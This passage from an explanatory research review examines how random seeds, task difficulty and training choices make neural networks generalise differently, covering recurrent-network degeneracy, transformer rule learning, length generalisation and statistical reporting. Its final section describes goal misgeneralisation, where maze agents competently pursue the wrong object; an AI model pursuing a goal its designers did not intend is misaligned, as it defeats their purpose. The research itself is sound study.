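Because swapping units leaves a network's function unchanged, *weight degeneracy* is the average distance between recurrent weight matrices after a program has reordered the units of one network to match the other:

d(W₁, W₂) = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

where P is a reordering. There are far too many orderings of 128 units to try them all, but the program did recover a distance of zero between a network and a shuffled copy of itself.

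Two networks that behave identically on every possible input can still have a large weight distance after their units are reordered. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a network computes the same function if we reverse the sign of a unit's bias and of every weight connecting it to the input, other units or the output, and reordering does not undo these sign changes.

### The main results

| Change | Dynamical degeneracy | Weight degeneracy | Behavioural degeneracy |
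|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Stronger feature learning | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| More units | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Low-rank or sparsity penalty | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Huang and colleagues also tested the effects on dynamics and weights in other networks and tasks. Difficulty had the same effects in GRU networks trained to generate sine waves, and all four factors had the same effects in networks trained to predict a chaotic system. These checks did not cover OOD behaviour, so the evidence for effects on it comes only from the original four tasks.

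### Harder tasks and the contravariance principle

Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder mainly by adding input and output channels, so a network had to solve several copies of a problem at once. For delayed discrimination, they also tried longer delays and a version in which the network had to report both the size and the sign of the difference between the pulses. Each change made the networks' dynamics more alike.

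The *contravariance principle* predicts this. Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024 that, for networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer and more similar solutions, because each new demand rules some out. The memory networks of Kurtkaya and colleagues are an example. When the task required silence after the response, limit cycles were the only solutions left.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of the principle for layered networks. They measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of units in a layer whose nonlinear effect the task requires. If a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activity exactly into the other's in two adjacent layers, then at least m of the d units in the earlier layer must match units in the other network one for one, apart from scale. For example, if a task requires 60 units and the layer has 100, at least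 60% of them match. They must match because each unit's nonlinearity creates a feature, such as a kink where the unit switches on, that a linear map cannot remove or move.

They proved that in *minimal* networks, which have no redundant units, a match at the last layer generally forces matches at all earlier layers. Huang and colleagues' networks are probably far from minimal, since Turner and colleagues solved a version of delayed discrimination with as few as 20 units. One-for-one matches between units would also tend to make the weights more similar, but the weights differed more on harder tasks.

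Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the distance between weights grows with task difficulty. Solutions to harder tasks may occupy smaller and more widely separated regions of weight space. Training on harder tasks also moves the weights further from their starting values, as they confirmed.

The effect could arise because the networks move further during training, even if the number and arrangement of solutions stay the same. Two networks that start a distance D apart and move distances m₁ and m₂ in unrelated directions end up about √(D² + m₁² + m₂²) apart. Before any reordering, two of the standard 128-unit networks start about 9.2 apart. If each moves a distance of 5, they finish about 11.6 apart. Weight degeneracy therefore partly measures how far the networks move during training.

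Part of the fall in dynamical degeneracy may also reflect a smaller overall scale of DSA distances, rather than smaller differences between networks. The noise floor was lower for the hardest version than for the easiest on all four tasks, and on path integration it fell by about half. Dividing each distance by its noise floor would be a useful check.

Averaging can also lower behavioural degeneracy, because mean squared error is averaged over output channels. If a network's errors on different channels are independent, going from one channel to four halves the standard deviation of the loss, even if the networks are no more consistent on any single channel. But lengthening the delay also reduced behavioural degeneracy without adding channels, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation.

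Huang and colleagues conclude that their findings validate the contravariance principle. The results for dynamics support it, but the principle covers all possible solutions, while the experiment includes only those that training finds. The alternative flip-flop solutions of Qian and Pehlevan, for example, did not appear in 40 ordinary runs. Networks might converge on harder tasks because few solutions exist, or because training favours one solution more strongly.

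In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, a theoretical paper on how the nervous system controls movement, Paclet and Duprat (2026) argue that the number of solutions matters less than how dissimilar they are, since a few very different solutions are more varied than many nearly identical ones. A harder task could remove most solutions and still leave two that have little in common. Huang and colleagues measured dissimilarity rather than counting solutions, and found that average dissimilarity in dynamics fell on harder tasks, though an average could still hide a small group of unusual networks.

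### Lazy learning and feature learning

A network can fit its training data without changing much internally, which researchers call *lazy learning*. Its random starting weights already produce many patterns of activity, or *features*, and training may only need to combine them. In *feature learning*, training changes these features to suit the task. Huang and colleagues compare a lazy network to a student who plugs numbers into a memorised formula, and a feature-learning network to one who learns the underlying concept.

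To control the strength of feature learning, they divided the network's output by a number γ:

output = (1/(γN)) × w · tanh(h)

where N is the number of units, h is the state and w holds the output weights. When γ is large, the original features produce only a very small output, so the network has to change more to reach the required size. Huang and colleagues also multiplied the size of the training steps by γ.

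They used two measures to check that this worked. One was the distance between the starting and final weights. The other, *kernel alignment*, is based on a table K, called the neural tangent kernel, whose entries describe how much a small training step on one input would change the output for another. If K₀ is the table before training and K_T the table after it, then

alignment = Tr(K_T K₀) / (‖K_T‖ ‖K₀‖)

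where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In completely lazy learning the table does not change and the alignment is 1. As γ increased, the weights moved further and the alignment fell, as intended.

Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights more different. Huang and colleagues think that lazy networks stay close to the random features they started with, while feature-learning networks tend to learn the same task-specific features. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in ordinary recurrent networks when they scaled the output and the training steps in a similar way.

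Harder tasks also led to stronger feature learning, with larger weight changes and lower alignment. When Huang and colleagues strengthened feature learning directly, behavioural degeneracy rose, yet it fell on harder tasks. Some other effect of difficulty, or the averaging over channels, must therefore have outweighed the effect of feature learning on behaviour.

### When dynamics converge and OOD scores diverge

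As γ increased, the networks' dynamics on the training trials became more alike, but their losses on longer trials varied more. Their average OOD loss also rose on delayed discrimination, sine wave generation and path integration. Huang and colleagues suggest that stronger feature learning makes the networks overfit by adapting to details of the training trials that do not apply to longer ones.

Because the mean and the standard deviation rose together, it is hard to tell whether the networks became less consistent or only less accurate. Suppose one group of networks has a mean OOD loss of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has a mean of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.08. Behavioural degeneracy is four times as high in the second group, but the standard deviation is 20% of the mean in both. Doubling every error in the first group would produce the second group's figures,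 because it would multiply each squared error by four.

The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, called the *coefficient of variation*, adjusts for this change of scale. Huang and colleagues reported it for the training losses but defined behavioural degeneracy by the standard deviation alone, although they plotted the mean OOD loss beside it for every factor. They also acknowledged that overfitting may account for part of the increase. Someone who has to use one of the networks may care about the absolute difference between a good run and a bad one, but the relative difference is better evidence of whether the networks generalise alike.

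The higher average loss matters on either measure. Networks with more similar dynamics performed worse on longer trials, so their similarity was not a sign of reliable generalisation. They may have converged on features that worked for the training trials but failed on longer ones, much like the ink detectors.

Networks whose dynamics look almost identical in training can also get different OOD scores. Huang and colleagues applied DSA only to activity from training trials, and small differences can build up on longer ones. For example, two one-unit networks might have to hold the value 1. If one multiplies its state by 1 at each step and the other by 0.995, their DSA distance is only 0.005. After 20 steps, the second network's value has dropped to 0.905, a squared error of 0.009, which would meet a training threshold of 0.01. After 40 steps, it has dropped to 0.818, a squared error of 0.033,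 while the first network still has no error.

### Larger networks and structural penalties

Adding units to a network usually makes it lazier, which would confuse the effect of size with that of feature learning. Huang and colleagues avoided this with *maximal update parameterisation*, which scales the starting weights, outputs and training steps to keep the strength of feature learning about the same at every size. Among networks of 64, 128 and 256 units, the larger ones were more alike at all three levels. A finer comparison of sizes from 32 to 512 units on the flip-flop task confirmed the trend for dynamics and weights.

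The researchers had expected larger networks to converge more consistently because earlier work had found that extra weights make training less likely to get stuck. Without the scaling rules, however, the widest flip-flop networks became much lazier, and their dynamics became less alike instead of more alike.

The result for weights is less secure, because the measure depends on network width. To compare networks of different widths, Huang and colleagues divided the distance between weight matrices by the number of weights. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, but the distance grows only in proportion to the width if the typical difference between individual weights stays the same. The normalised distance therefore tends to shrink as networks get wider. With the starting weights used in this experiment, it would at least halve between 64 and 256 units before any training.

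For the other comparison, they added one of two penalties to the training loss:

- A *sparsity* penalty, λ × Σ|w|, adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to zero.
- A *low-rank* penalty, λ × Σσ, adds up the singular values σ of the recurrent weight matrix, which describe how strongly it acts along different directions. This pushes the network to use only a few directions.

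In both cases, λ sets the penalty's strength. Both penalties lowered the spread at all three levels on all four tasks. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the penalties remove features the task doesn't need, which leaves fewer ways for networks to differ.

The lower weight degeneracy is unsurprising, since both penalties shrink the weights, and halving every weight in two networks halves the distance between their weights. The effects on dynamics and behaviour are more informative, because they show that a penalty can make networks more consistent, though not that it leads them to the best solution. A penalty that strengthened the usual bias of training towards simple solutions could make the alternatives that Qian and Pehlevan found even harder to reach, including those that did better under noise.

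### What a DSA distance can establish

The interpretation of dynamical degeneracy depends on whether DSA detects differences in computation. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that it can fail in both directions. They count two systems as equivalent if one becomes the other when its states are relabelled, a property known as *topological conjugacy*. If f and g are the systems' update rules and h is the relabelling, this means that

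h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. In other words, updating and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then updating.

If a point moves halfway to the middle of a ruler at every step, using a ruler with unevenly spaced markings changes the recorded positions but not the process. DSA allows only rotations and reflections, so it may treat the uneven markings as a difference in dynamics. Godara and colleagues tested systems of this kind under increasingly uneven relabellings. The DSA distance, adjusted for matrix size, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8, although the processes remained equivalent.

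They also constructed two non-equivalent systems that an ideal version of DSA could not tell apart. One shifts infinite sequences made from two symbols, and the other shifts infinite sequences made from three. The systems have different numbers of repeating sequences, so no relabelling can convert one into the other. But a transformation of the kind DSA allows makes their linear descriptions match exactly.

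Godara and colleagues propose an alternative that searches only among relabellings of states. In the ruler-like tests, the distance it measured stayed below about 0.08. However, they gave it a family of relabellings that included the correct one, which nobody would know in advance for two trained networks.

The noise floor doesn't address this problem, because it compares each network with itself and so involves no relabelling. The networks of Huang and colleagues might therefore have become more alike in how they encoded information rather than in what they computed. If only the encodings had converged, the networks' activity patterns should also have become more alike when compared with SVCCA, a method that ignores how the patterns change over time. They did not consistently do so, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The lower DSA distances probably reflect some real convergence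 in dynamics, though they can't show that any two networks use the same algorithm.

### Do internal differences matter without a new condition?

Paclet and Duprat make a more basic objection to the internal measures. They call parts of a system *redundant* if they have the same effect in every condition, and *degenerate* if they have the same effect in one condition but can differ in others. We can't tell which they are by observing only one condition. Paclet and Duprat therefore argue that only the behavioural measure of Huang and colleagues tests for degeneracy, because only that measure puts the networks in a condition they were not trained for. The distances between dynamics and between weights measure how much the solutions vary, but not whether the variation has any effect.

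They illustrate the point with Powell and colleagues' experiment on crabs, in which two neural mechanisms produced nearly the same chewing rhythm. A hormone made the rhythms diverge, so the mechanisms were degenerate with respect to the hormone. But a signal from a sensory nerve affected both rhythms in similar ways, so the mechanisms were redundant with respect to that signal. On this view, one can say how degenerate a set of networks is only for a particular output and change of conditions.

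The objection is clearly right about weights, since reversing the signs around a unit changes only the weights. The feature-learning results also support it, because dynamical and behavioural degeneracy moved in opposite directions. But the crab experiment shows the weakness of a single behavioural test, since with only the sensory signal, the researchers would have missed the difference between the mechanisms. Internal comparisons can suggest which new conditions to try, such as a range of delays when some networks use limit cycles.

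### What one standard deviation leaves out

Huang and colleagues tested only one kind of OOD change, longer trials or delays. They note that the same measure would work for noisy inputs or other disturbances. The earlier stress tests on images give little reason to expect networks to rank the same way on different tests. The results also come from networks with at most a few hundred units trained on four simple tasks, so they may not extend to large networks trained on text or images.

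Networks with equal losses can also give very different outputs, as in the three-network example. Suppose that the correct output is a sine wave and that, late in a long trial, one network runs 60° ahead of it and another 60° behind. Over a full cycle, each has a mean squared error of 0.5, so the standard deviation of their losses is zero. The mean squared difference between their outputs is 1.5, three times the error of either one. Measuring pairwise differences between outputs would reveal this and require no new trials.

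A standard deviation can also be misleading when a few networks behave very differently from the rest. If 49 networks had a loss of 0.10 and one had a loss of 2.00, the standard deviation would be 0.27, even though the 49 agreed exactly. In a real example from *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), one sequence model was trained on a parity task with five seeds. Four of the networks scored about 73% on sequences of length 64 and the fifth scored 100%. The average of 78% doesn't describe any of them, so the paper also gives the result for each seed.

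The comparison between dynamics and behaviour is also limited because it uses averages over whole conditions. Huang and colleagues suggest that harder tasks make OOD behaviour more consistent by making dynamics more similar, but differences in dynamics and in OOD behaviour could both shrink for separate reasons. A more direct test would be to check whether, within one condition, pairs of networks with similar dynamics also have similar OOD outputs. Ding and colleagues made this kind of comparison for individual copies of BERT, and Turner and colleagues found that features of a network's activity only partly predicted its type of solution. The 1,225 pairs in each condition would allow a similar analysis here.

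### Noise, activity and longer delays

Noise may also matter, though Huang and colleagues did not vary it. Qian and Pehlevan later analysed how it affects their linear memory networks, which have to output a stored number after a delay τ. At each moment, let x be the activity produced by an input of 1, and let q describe how much a small disturbance to each unit would change the output at time τ. Since the network is linear and its output at time τ must be 1, q · x = 1 throughout the delay. So when activity is low, the output must be sensitive to small disturbances.

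If E_x and E_q are the total squared sizes of x and q over time, it follows that

E_x E_q ≥ τ²

Doubling the delay quadruples this minimum. Two networks can thus perform the noiseless task equally well even if one uses little activity and is fragile while the other uses more and is robust. A test with added noise could distinguish them even if a longer delay without noise did not.

Qian and Pehlevan also trained nonlinear networks on a task used with mice, in which a cue indicates left or right and the animal responds after a delay. When the signal to respond came late or not at all, only networks trained with noise reliably held the choice through the longer wait. Noise during training can therefore affect performance on almost the same OOD test that Huang and colleagues used for delayed discrimination.

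The same work suggests that DSA could miss differences that matter. In networks that used little activity, some directions that accounted for very little of the variance strongly influenced the output. Huang and colleagues' DSA procedure discards the last 1% of the variance, which could include such directions. This is probably a smaller problem for their networks, because ordinary training tends to find solutions in which the largest patterns of activity also control the output.

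## Small transformers that learn one of two rules

In several experiments, small transformers, the same type of network as BERT, fell into separate groups after training. The experimenters chose training data that fit two rules equally well, then tested the networks on OOD inputs for which the rules give different answers. A network's answers on these inputs therefore show which rule it follows, if it follows either.

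### Two ways to form a question

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A learner who sees only sentences like this one could infer either of two rules:

- *Linear rule*: move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- *Hierarchical rule*: move the auxiliary that belongs to the main clause.

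The rules produce different questions when another clause with its own auxiliary comes before the main verb. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer transformers on this task from scratch. Every question in the training data and the ID test fitted both rules, while every question in the OOD test fitted only the hierarchical rule. A network scores 100% on the OOD test if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear rule.

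Half of the training data came from a second task, repeating a statement word for word. These statements could include the kind of sentence that had to be left out of the questions. A clause is *centre-embedded* when it interrupts another clause, as "who doesn't sing" does above. In a *right-branching* sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, as "that do wait" does. Qin and colleagues varied the proportions of centre-embedded and right-branching statements and trained 50 networks with different seeds on each mix.

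All the networks had perfect in-distribution accuracy. When the training data contained no centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements were centre-embedded, most networks learned it. Replacing 1% of those statements with right-branching ones made networks noticeably less likely to learn the rule.

### Runs that settle and runs that keep changing

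On the original version of the dataset, every run had 0% OOD accuracy shortly after the training loss levelled off. If Qin and colleagues had stopped training there, they would have measured no spread, even though every network was wrong on the OOD inputs. As training continued, many runs began to use the hierarchical rule, and OOD accuracy began to differ between runs. In some runs it also swung widely from one saved version to the next, while ID accuracy stayed constant.

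To measure these swings, they tested each network every 2,000 steps and calculated the *total variation* of its OOD accuracy:

TV = (1/|T|) × Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|

Acc_t is the accuracy at test t, and |T| is the number of tests, which is about 150 for a run of 300,000 steps. If accuracy climbs from 0% to 100% without falling, the changes add up to 100 points whether the climb is slow or sudden, and dividing by 150 tests gives a total variation of about 0.7 points. If accuracy alternates between 40% and 60%, every change is 20 points, so the total variation is also 20 points. The measure is therefore higher for runs that keep reversing direction than for runs that learn late.

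Qin and colleagues compared five mixes of statements. In all five, the runs with stable OOD accuracy ended at 0% or 100%, while less stable runs tended to end in between. Training data dominated by one kind of statement usually led to a single rule. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, some stable runs ended at 0% and others at 100%.

The two groups are clearly visible only after the unstable runs are set aside. An unstable run's final score depends partly on when training stopped, so the standard deviation across final scores reflects both lasting and temporary differences between networks. Comparing saved versions of a single run, as *Signal and Noise* proposes, would miss the lasting differences, because the score would not fluctuate in a run that had settled at 0% or in one that had settled at 100%.

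### Complex data and diverse data

In right-branching sentences, a verb is usually close to its subject, so a network can predict the verb from the few words before it. In centre-embedded sentences, a clause of variable length separates the subject from its verb, and the network has to keep track of which subject goes with which verb. Qin and colleagues call data with many centre-embedded sentences *complex*. They argue that learning to predict these sentences favours a tree-like representation of grammar, which the network can also use to form questions.

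A second task, in which the networks changed sentences from the past to the present tense, gave similar results. The networks had to choose between "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles" and "My zebra behind the peacocks smile". The linear rule matches the verb to the nearest noun, so it wrongly picks "smile". When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most networks scored below chance on right-branching OOD sentences like this one. As the share rose to 50%, most networks came to succeed on both kinds of sentence.

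The *diversity* of the data also mattered. Qin and colleagues defined it as the number of different sentence structures, ignoring the choice of words. They varied it among centre-embedded statements and found three outcomes:

| Different structures | OOD accuracy during training | What the networks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | The hierarchical rule, but only for familiar structures |
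| 5 to 20 | Unstable | Different behaviour from seed to seed |
| 50 or more | Stable | The hierarchical rule in general |

A stable run may therefore not have learned a general rule. Networks that had seen only one structure applied the hierarchical rule to similar sentences, but scored about 25% on very different ones, no better than random guessing. To separate stable runs that had learned a general rule from those that had not, Qin and colleagues also reported the share of runs that had committed to a rule, defined as OOD accuracy above 95% or below 5%.

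They then repeated the experiment with statements that were 99% right-branching, and varied the structures only within the remaining 1%. The same three stages appeared, except that the most diverse data now consistently led the networks to the linear rule, which was the wrong one. Diversity made generalisation more consistent in both experiments.

Runs were least predictable at intermediate levels of complexity, where neither kind of sentence dominated. In the recurrent networks of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, OOD scores varied less on harder tasks. But Huang and colleagues gave the networks more to do, while Qin and colleagues changed how strongly the data favoured each rule.

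### Brackets and an unexpected third rule

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In training, the strings to accept were properly nested, like "(())", and the strings to reject had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could correctly classify these strings by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The out-of-distribution strings, such as ")(", had equal counts but incorrect nesting.

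All 270 networks reached at least 99% ID accuracy. On the OOD strings, 66 networks accepted everything, consistent with the counting rule, and 28 rejected at least 90%, consistent with the nesting rule. Another 18 appeared to judge each string only by its first bracket, accepting it if that bracket was an opening one. They can't have relied on this rule for ID strings, because their ID accuracy would have been low. Li and colleagues suggest that these networks learned the rule early in training and later suppressed it only on ID strings.

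Those 18 networks scored about 55% on the OOD test, because about 55% of its strings start with a closing bracket. They gave almost identical answers, whereas two networks that guessed independently with this accuracy would disagree on about half of the strings. A score near 50% can therefore look like guessing even when many networks share a rule, and only comparing their individual answers will reveal it.

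Across the 270 networks, Li and colleagues varied the seed, the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads and the strength of a penalty on large weights. The first-bracket rule appeared only in one-layer networks trained without the penalty. Of those 30 networks, 18 learned it and 12 did not, so the rule a network followed still depended on its seed.

Li and colleagues could partly predict a network's rule from its activity on familiar strings. Some attention heads distinguish positions where closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the OOD strings, but about a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head. In 79 question-formation networks that differed essentially only in their seeds, a head that focused on the main auxiliary also predicted the rule,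 but less precisely.

The heads do not always cause the behaviour they predict. When Li and colleagues forced the bracket networks to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of head followed the nesting rule less, but networks with another type followed it more. In the question-formation networks, disabling the relevant heads made almost no difference. Internal differences can therefore help predict how networks will generalise, even when they don't explain how the networks compute their answers.

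### Adding numbers longer than any in training

Larger language models sometimes have an ability that slightly smaller models show no sign of. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that such jumps can arise by chance when the scores of different training runs cluster around two values. They tested this by training 200 small transformers with different seeds at each of a range of sizes. The networks learned to add numbers with up to 35 digits, and the OOD test used 40-digit numbers. A sum counted as correct only if every digit was right.

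The smallest networks all failed. At larger sizes the scores formed two groups, one of networks that failed and one of networks that did well. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of networks that scored above 20% and the average score of those networks generally rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three. A researcher who trained one network at each size would probably see a sudden jump in score, at a size that depended on the seeds.

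The strict scoring alone could have created the two peaks, because it can make a modest difference in accuracy per digit look like the difference between failure and success. If a network gets each of 40 digits right independently with probability 0.9, it will get the whole sum right only 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5% of the time. With a probability of 0.999 per digit, it will get 96% of the sums right.

To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues replaced the score with a continuous measure. For each sum x they took the largest loss on any single symbol of the answer, then averaged over all the sums in the test set X:

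error = (1/|X|) × Σ over x of [ max over i of L_i(x) ]

L_i(x) is the loss on symbol i, which rises smoothly as the network gives the correct symbol a lower probability. The score is the largest of these losses because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong but barely affects the average loss over all its digits. The networks still formed two groups, so the scoring did not create the groups.

A second experiment trained networks to count upwards from one number to another, with 250 seeds at each network size. The training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and the test sequences had 60. Every one-layer network, whatever its width, was close to perfect at the training length and failed at twice that length. Among four-layer networks, the average OOD score first fell and then rose as width increased. The average among successful networks, those scoring above 50%, rose throughout, so the overall average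 dipped because fewer networks succeeded. Judged by the overall average alone, the wider networks would have seemed worse at counting.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks on question formation, with 80 seeds per condition and twice as many training steps as Qin and colleagues. When 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, the scores of three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored close to 100%, but some scored 0%. The six-layer networks were more likely to apply a rule consistently, but also to fail completely.

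### Language models with some of their weights reset

Training a large language model 80 times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues imitated separate runs with a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that has half a billion weights. They reset the weights in its final attention layer and output layer to random values, then continued to train the whole model. They did this 80 times for each of several mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection.

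When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most models scored close to 0% because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one group scored near 0% and another scored 25%, the score for guessing among four options, or more. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored about 25% or higher. A version with 1.5 billion weights already reached that level at 10%.

At the 10% mixture, the distribution of loss across runs also had more than one peak on the exam questions, but only one on the training data. The two groups therefore do not seem to result from some runs training badly.

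This is not a strict OOD test, because the training and test questions came from the same collection. All 80 models also took most of their weights from one pre-trained model, which probably made them more alike than separately pre-trained models. Many of the models in the better group did little more than answer in the right format, so the experiment is better evidence about learning a format than about reasoning. It also shows that two peaks can appear in a model much larger than the ones trained on brackets or addition.

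### The standard deviation of an all-or-nothing result

Suppose that a share p of the networks scores 1 on an OOD test and the rest score 0. Their average score is p. Each success lies 1 − p above the average and each failure lies p below it, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)[(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p)

and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

| Share that succeeds | Standard deviation |
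|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 |

A training procedure that succeeds in 10% of runs has the same standard deviation, 0.3, as one that succeeds in 90%. A procedure that always fails, like the one for the one-layer counting networks, has a standard deviation of zero. Raising the success rate from 10% to 50% increases the standard deviation to 0.5, so choosing the procedure with the smaller spread would mean rejecting the improvement.

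Pairwise disagreement equals 2p(1 − p) when the two rules conflict on every OOD question, so it has the same symmetry. Both measures show how consistent the networks are with one another, but not how reliable they are.

If a fraction p of the networks succeed and average a, while the rest average b, the difference between the groups contributes p(1 − p)(a − b)² to the variance. Variation within each group adds to that. The spread therefore also shrinks when the successful networks get worse and a falls towards b.

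In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026), one network design had a mean accuracy of 33.0% on sequences of length 160, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points across seeds. At length 320, the mean fell to 23.0% and the standard deviation to 2.9 points. The paper warns that a small standard deviation near chance does not indicate reliable generalisation.

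### What to report instead

The simplest remedy is to publish every network's score in a plot or a table. Fifty numbers take little space, and a reader can see whether they form one group or two. If they form two, the share of networks that succeeded and the average score within each group are more informative than one overall average. The report should also state the threshold for success, preferably one chosen before the results are known. Zhao and colleagues used 20% for addition and 50% for counting. The exact threshold hardly matters unless many scores lie between the groups, in which case it can change the result considerably.

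The share of networks that succeed also needs a margin of error. If 45 of 50 networks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 78% to 97%. If five of five succeed, the interval still extends down to 48%.

Medians can hide failures. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pre-trained image models to judge whether two objects are the same. Their best type of model had a median accuracy above 95% on each of three unfamiliar kinds of object. Each median came from five seeds, and according to a footnote, one of the five did much worse, as did two of the five for another type of model. The median of five scores is the third highest, so it would not change if the two worst networks failed completely.

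Very few runs are not enough to tell an occasional failure from ordinary variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of the same procedure for fine-tuning a language model to reason in Greek. Two scored about 76% and the third 68.7%, which the paper interprets as an occasional failure. The standard deviation across runs was 4.4 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 27.7). If the low score was a failure, one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate between 1% and 91%.

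A statistical test can help when it is unclear whether there are two groups. The usual choice is Hartigan's *dip test*, which *Z-Dip* (2025) defines as follows. Let F_N(x) be the share of the N networks that score x or less. The test compares this curve with the curves G of all distributions that have a single peak, and finds the closest one:

Dip = min over G of [ max over x of |F_N(x) − G(x)| ]

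The dip is large when no distribution with a single peak fits the scores well. To see how large it could be by chance, researchers calculate it for many uniform random samples of the same size, as *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) describes. By convention, the scores count as having more than one peak if fewer than 5% of the random samples have a dip at least as large. *Z-Dip* rescales the statistic so that a single threshold works for every sample size. Zhao and colleagues applied the original test to the losses of their 80 Qwen2.5 models at the 10% mixture, and the probability of a dip at least that large in a uniform sample was below 0.1%.

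The test is weak when one group is small, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that all the networks generalise alike. If every network scores either 0 or 1, the dip is half the share of the smaller group, which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.05 when one network in ten fails. With fifty networks, the dip has to exceed about 0.06 to be significant. The test would therefore miss five complete failures among fifty, although they would be obvious in a plot. Detecting that failure rate would take roughly a hundred networks.

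### Initial weights or the order of the data?

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, varied the initial weights and the order of the training examples separately. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. To make long sums easier, they wrote the digits in reverse order and labelled each position with a symbol, so the network could match the digits to be added.

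The best of ten networks got more than 98% of the 100-digit sums right. All ten saw the training data in the same order and were perfect at the lengths they trained on, but their accuracy on longer sums varied greatly. The best result shows that this kind of network can learn to extrapolate to 100-digit sums, but the other nine are needed to judge how reliably the training procedure produces networks that do.

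Zhou and colleagues then combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders to train 15 networks. Accuracy varied between data orders even when the initial weights were the same, so both the weights and the data order matter. Li and colleagues found the same in their bracket networks, where changing either one could shift OOD accuracy by more than 90 points. This agrees with what Summers and Dinneen saw in image classifiers.

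Some initial weights seemed to give good results regardless of data order, and Zhou and colleagues compare them to winning lottery tickets. Luck could produce the same pattern. If every run had an independent 80% chance of success, a given set of initial weights would succeed with all five data orders 33% of the time, and at least one of three sets would do so about 70% of the time. Testing the promising weights with new data orders would show whether the weights or luck explained the results.

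*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained networks to add numbers of up to 16 digits alongside related tasks with up to 32. The ability to handle longer numbers carried over to addition in some runs but not others. Each task combination had five seeds and a fixed dataset, so the paper attributes the differences entirely to the initial weights. But accuracy on the longer sums also fluctuated strongly within single runs, so part of the difference may depend on when training stopped, as it did in the unstable question-formation runs.

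It is less clear whether larger networks are more reliable. Zhou and colleagues saw no noticeable fall in variation among networks as size increased from 25 million to 268 million weights, while Zhao and colleagues found that the success rate for addition rose with size. Zhou and colleagues used a much harder test, with numbers 2.5 times as long as in training, compared with 1.14 times for Zhao and colleagues. They also repeated most experiments only five times, too few to detect a moderate change in the success rate.

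### Agents that prefer a colour or a shape

The seed can also affect which goal an agent pursues. In an earlier experiment, Di Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it usually went to the gem. This is *goal misgeneralisation* if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, because the agent still moves competently but towards the wrong object.

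Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the maze so that a training run took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents. They tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about four steps on average and an agent moving at random needed 96, so the researchers could tell from the step count whether an agent had lost its ability to navigate or only had a different goal. Because agents sometimes cross one object on the way to another, the researchers counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

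Most of the first 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and a few had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered the same agents a green line instead of a red one, many preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. The agents differed only in their training seed. A test with the red line alone would have made them look much more alike than they were.

The agents receive each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. During training, an agent could find the yellow line from the red numbers alone or from the green numbers alone. On a black background, a green line is invisible to an agent that relies on red, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on green can see both objects, and the green line looks exactly like the line it learned to find. The apparent preference for shape may therefore be an arbitrary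 choice between two colour channels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. An agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variance in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The colour channel therefore explains much of the behaviour, but some agents did not fit this explanation. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had also learned something about shape.

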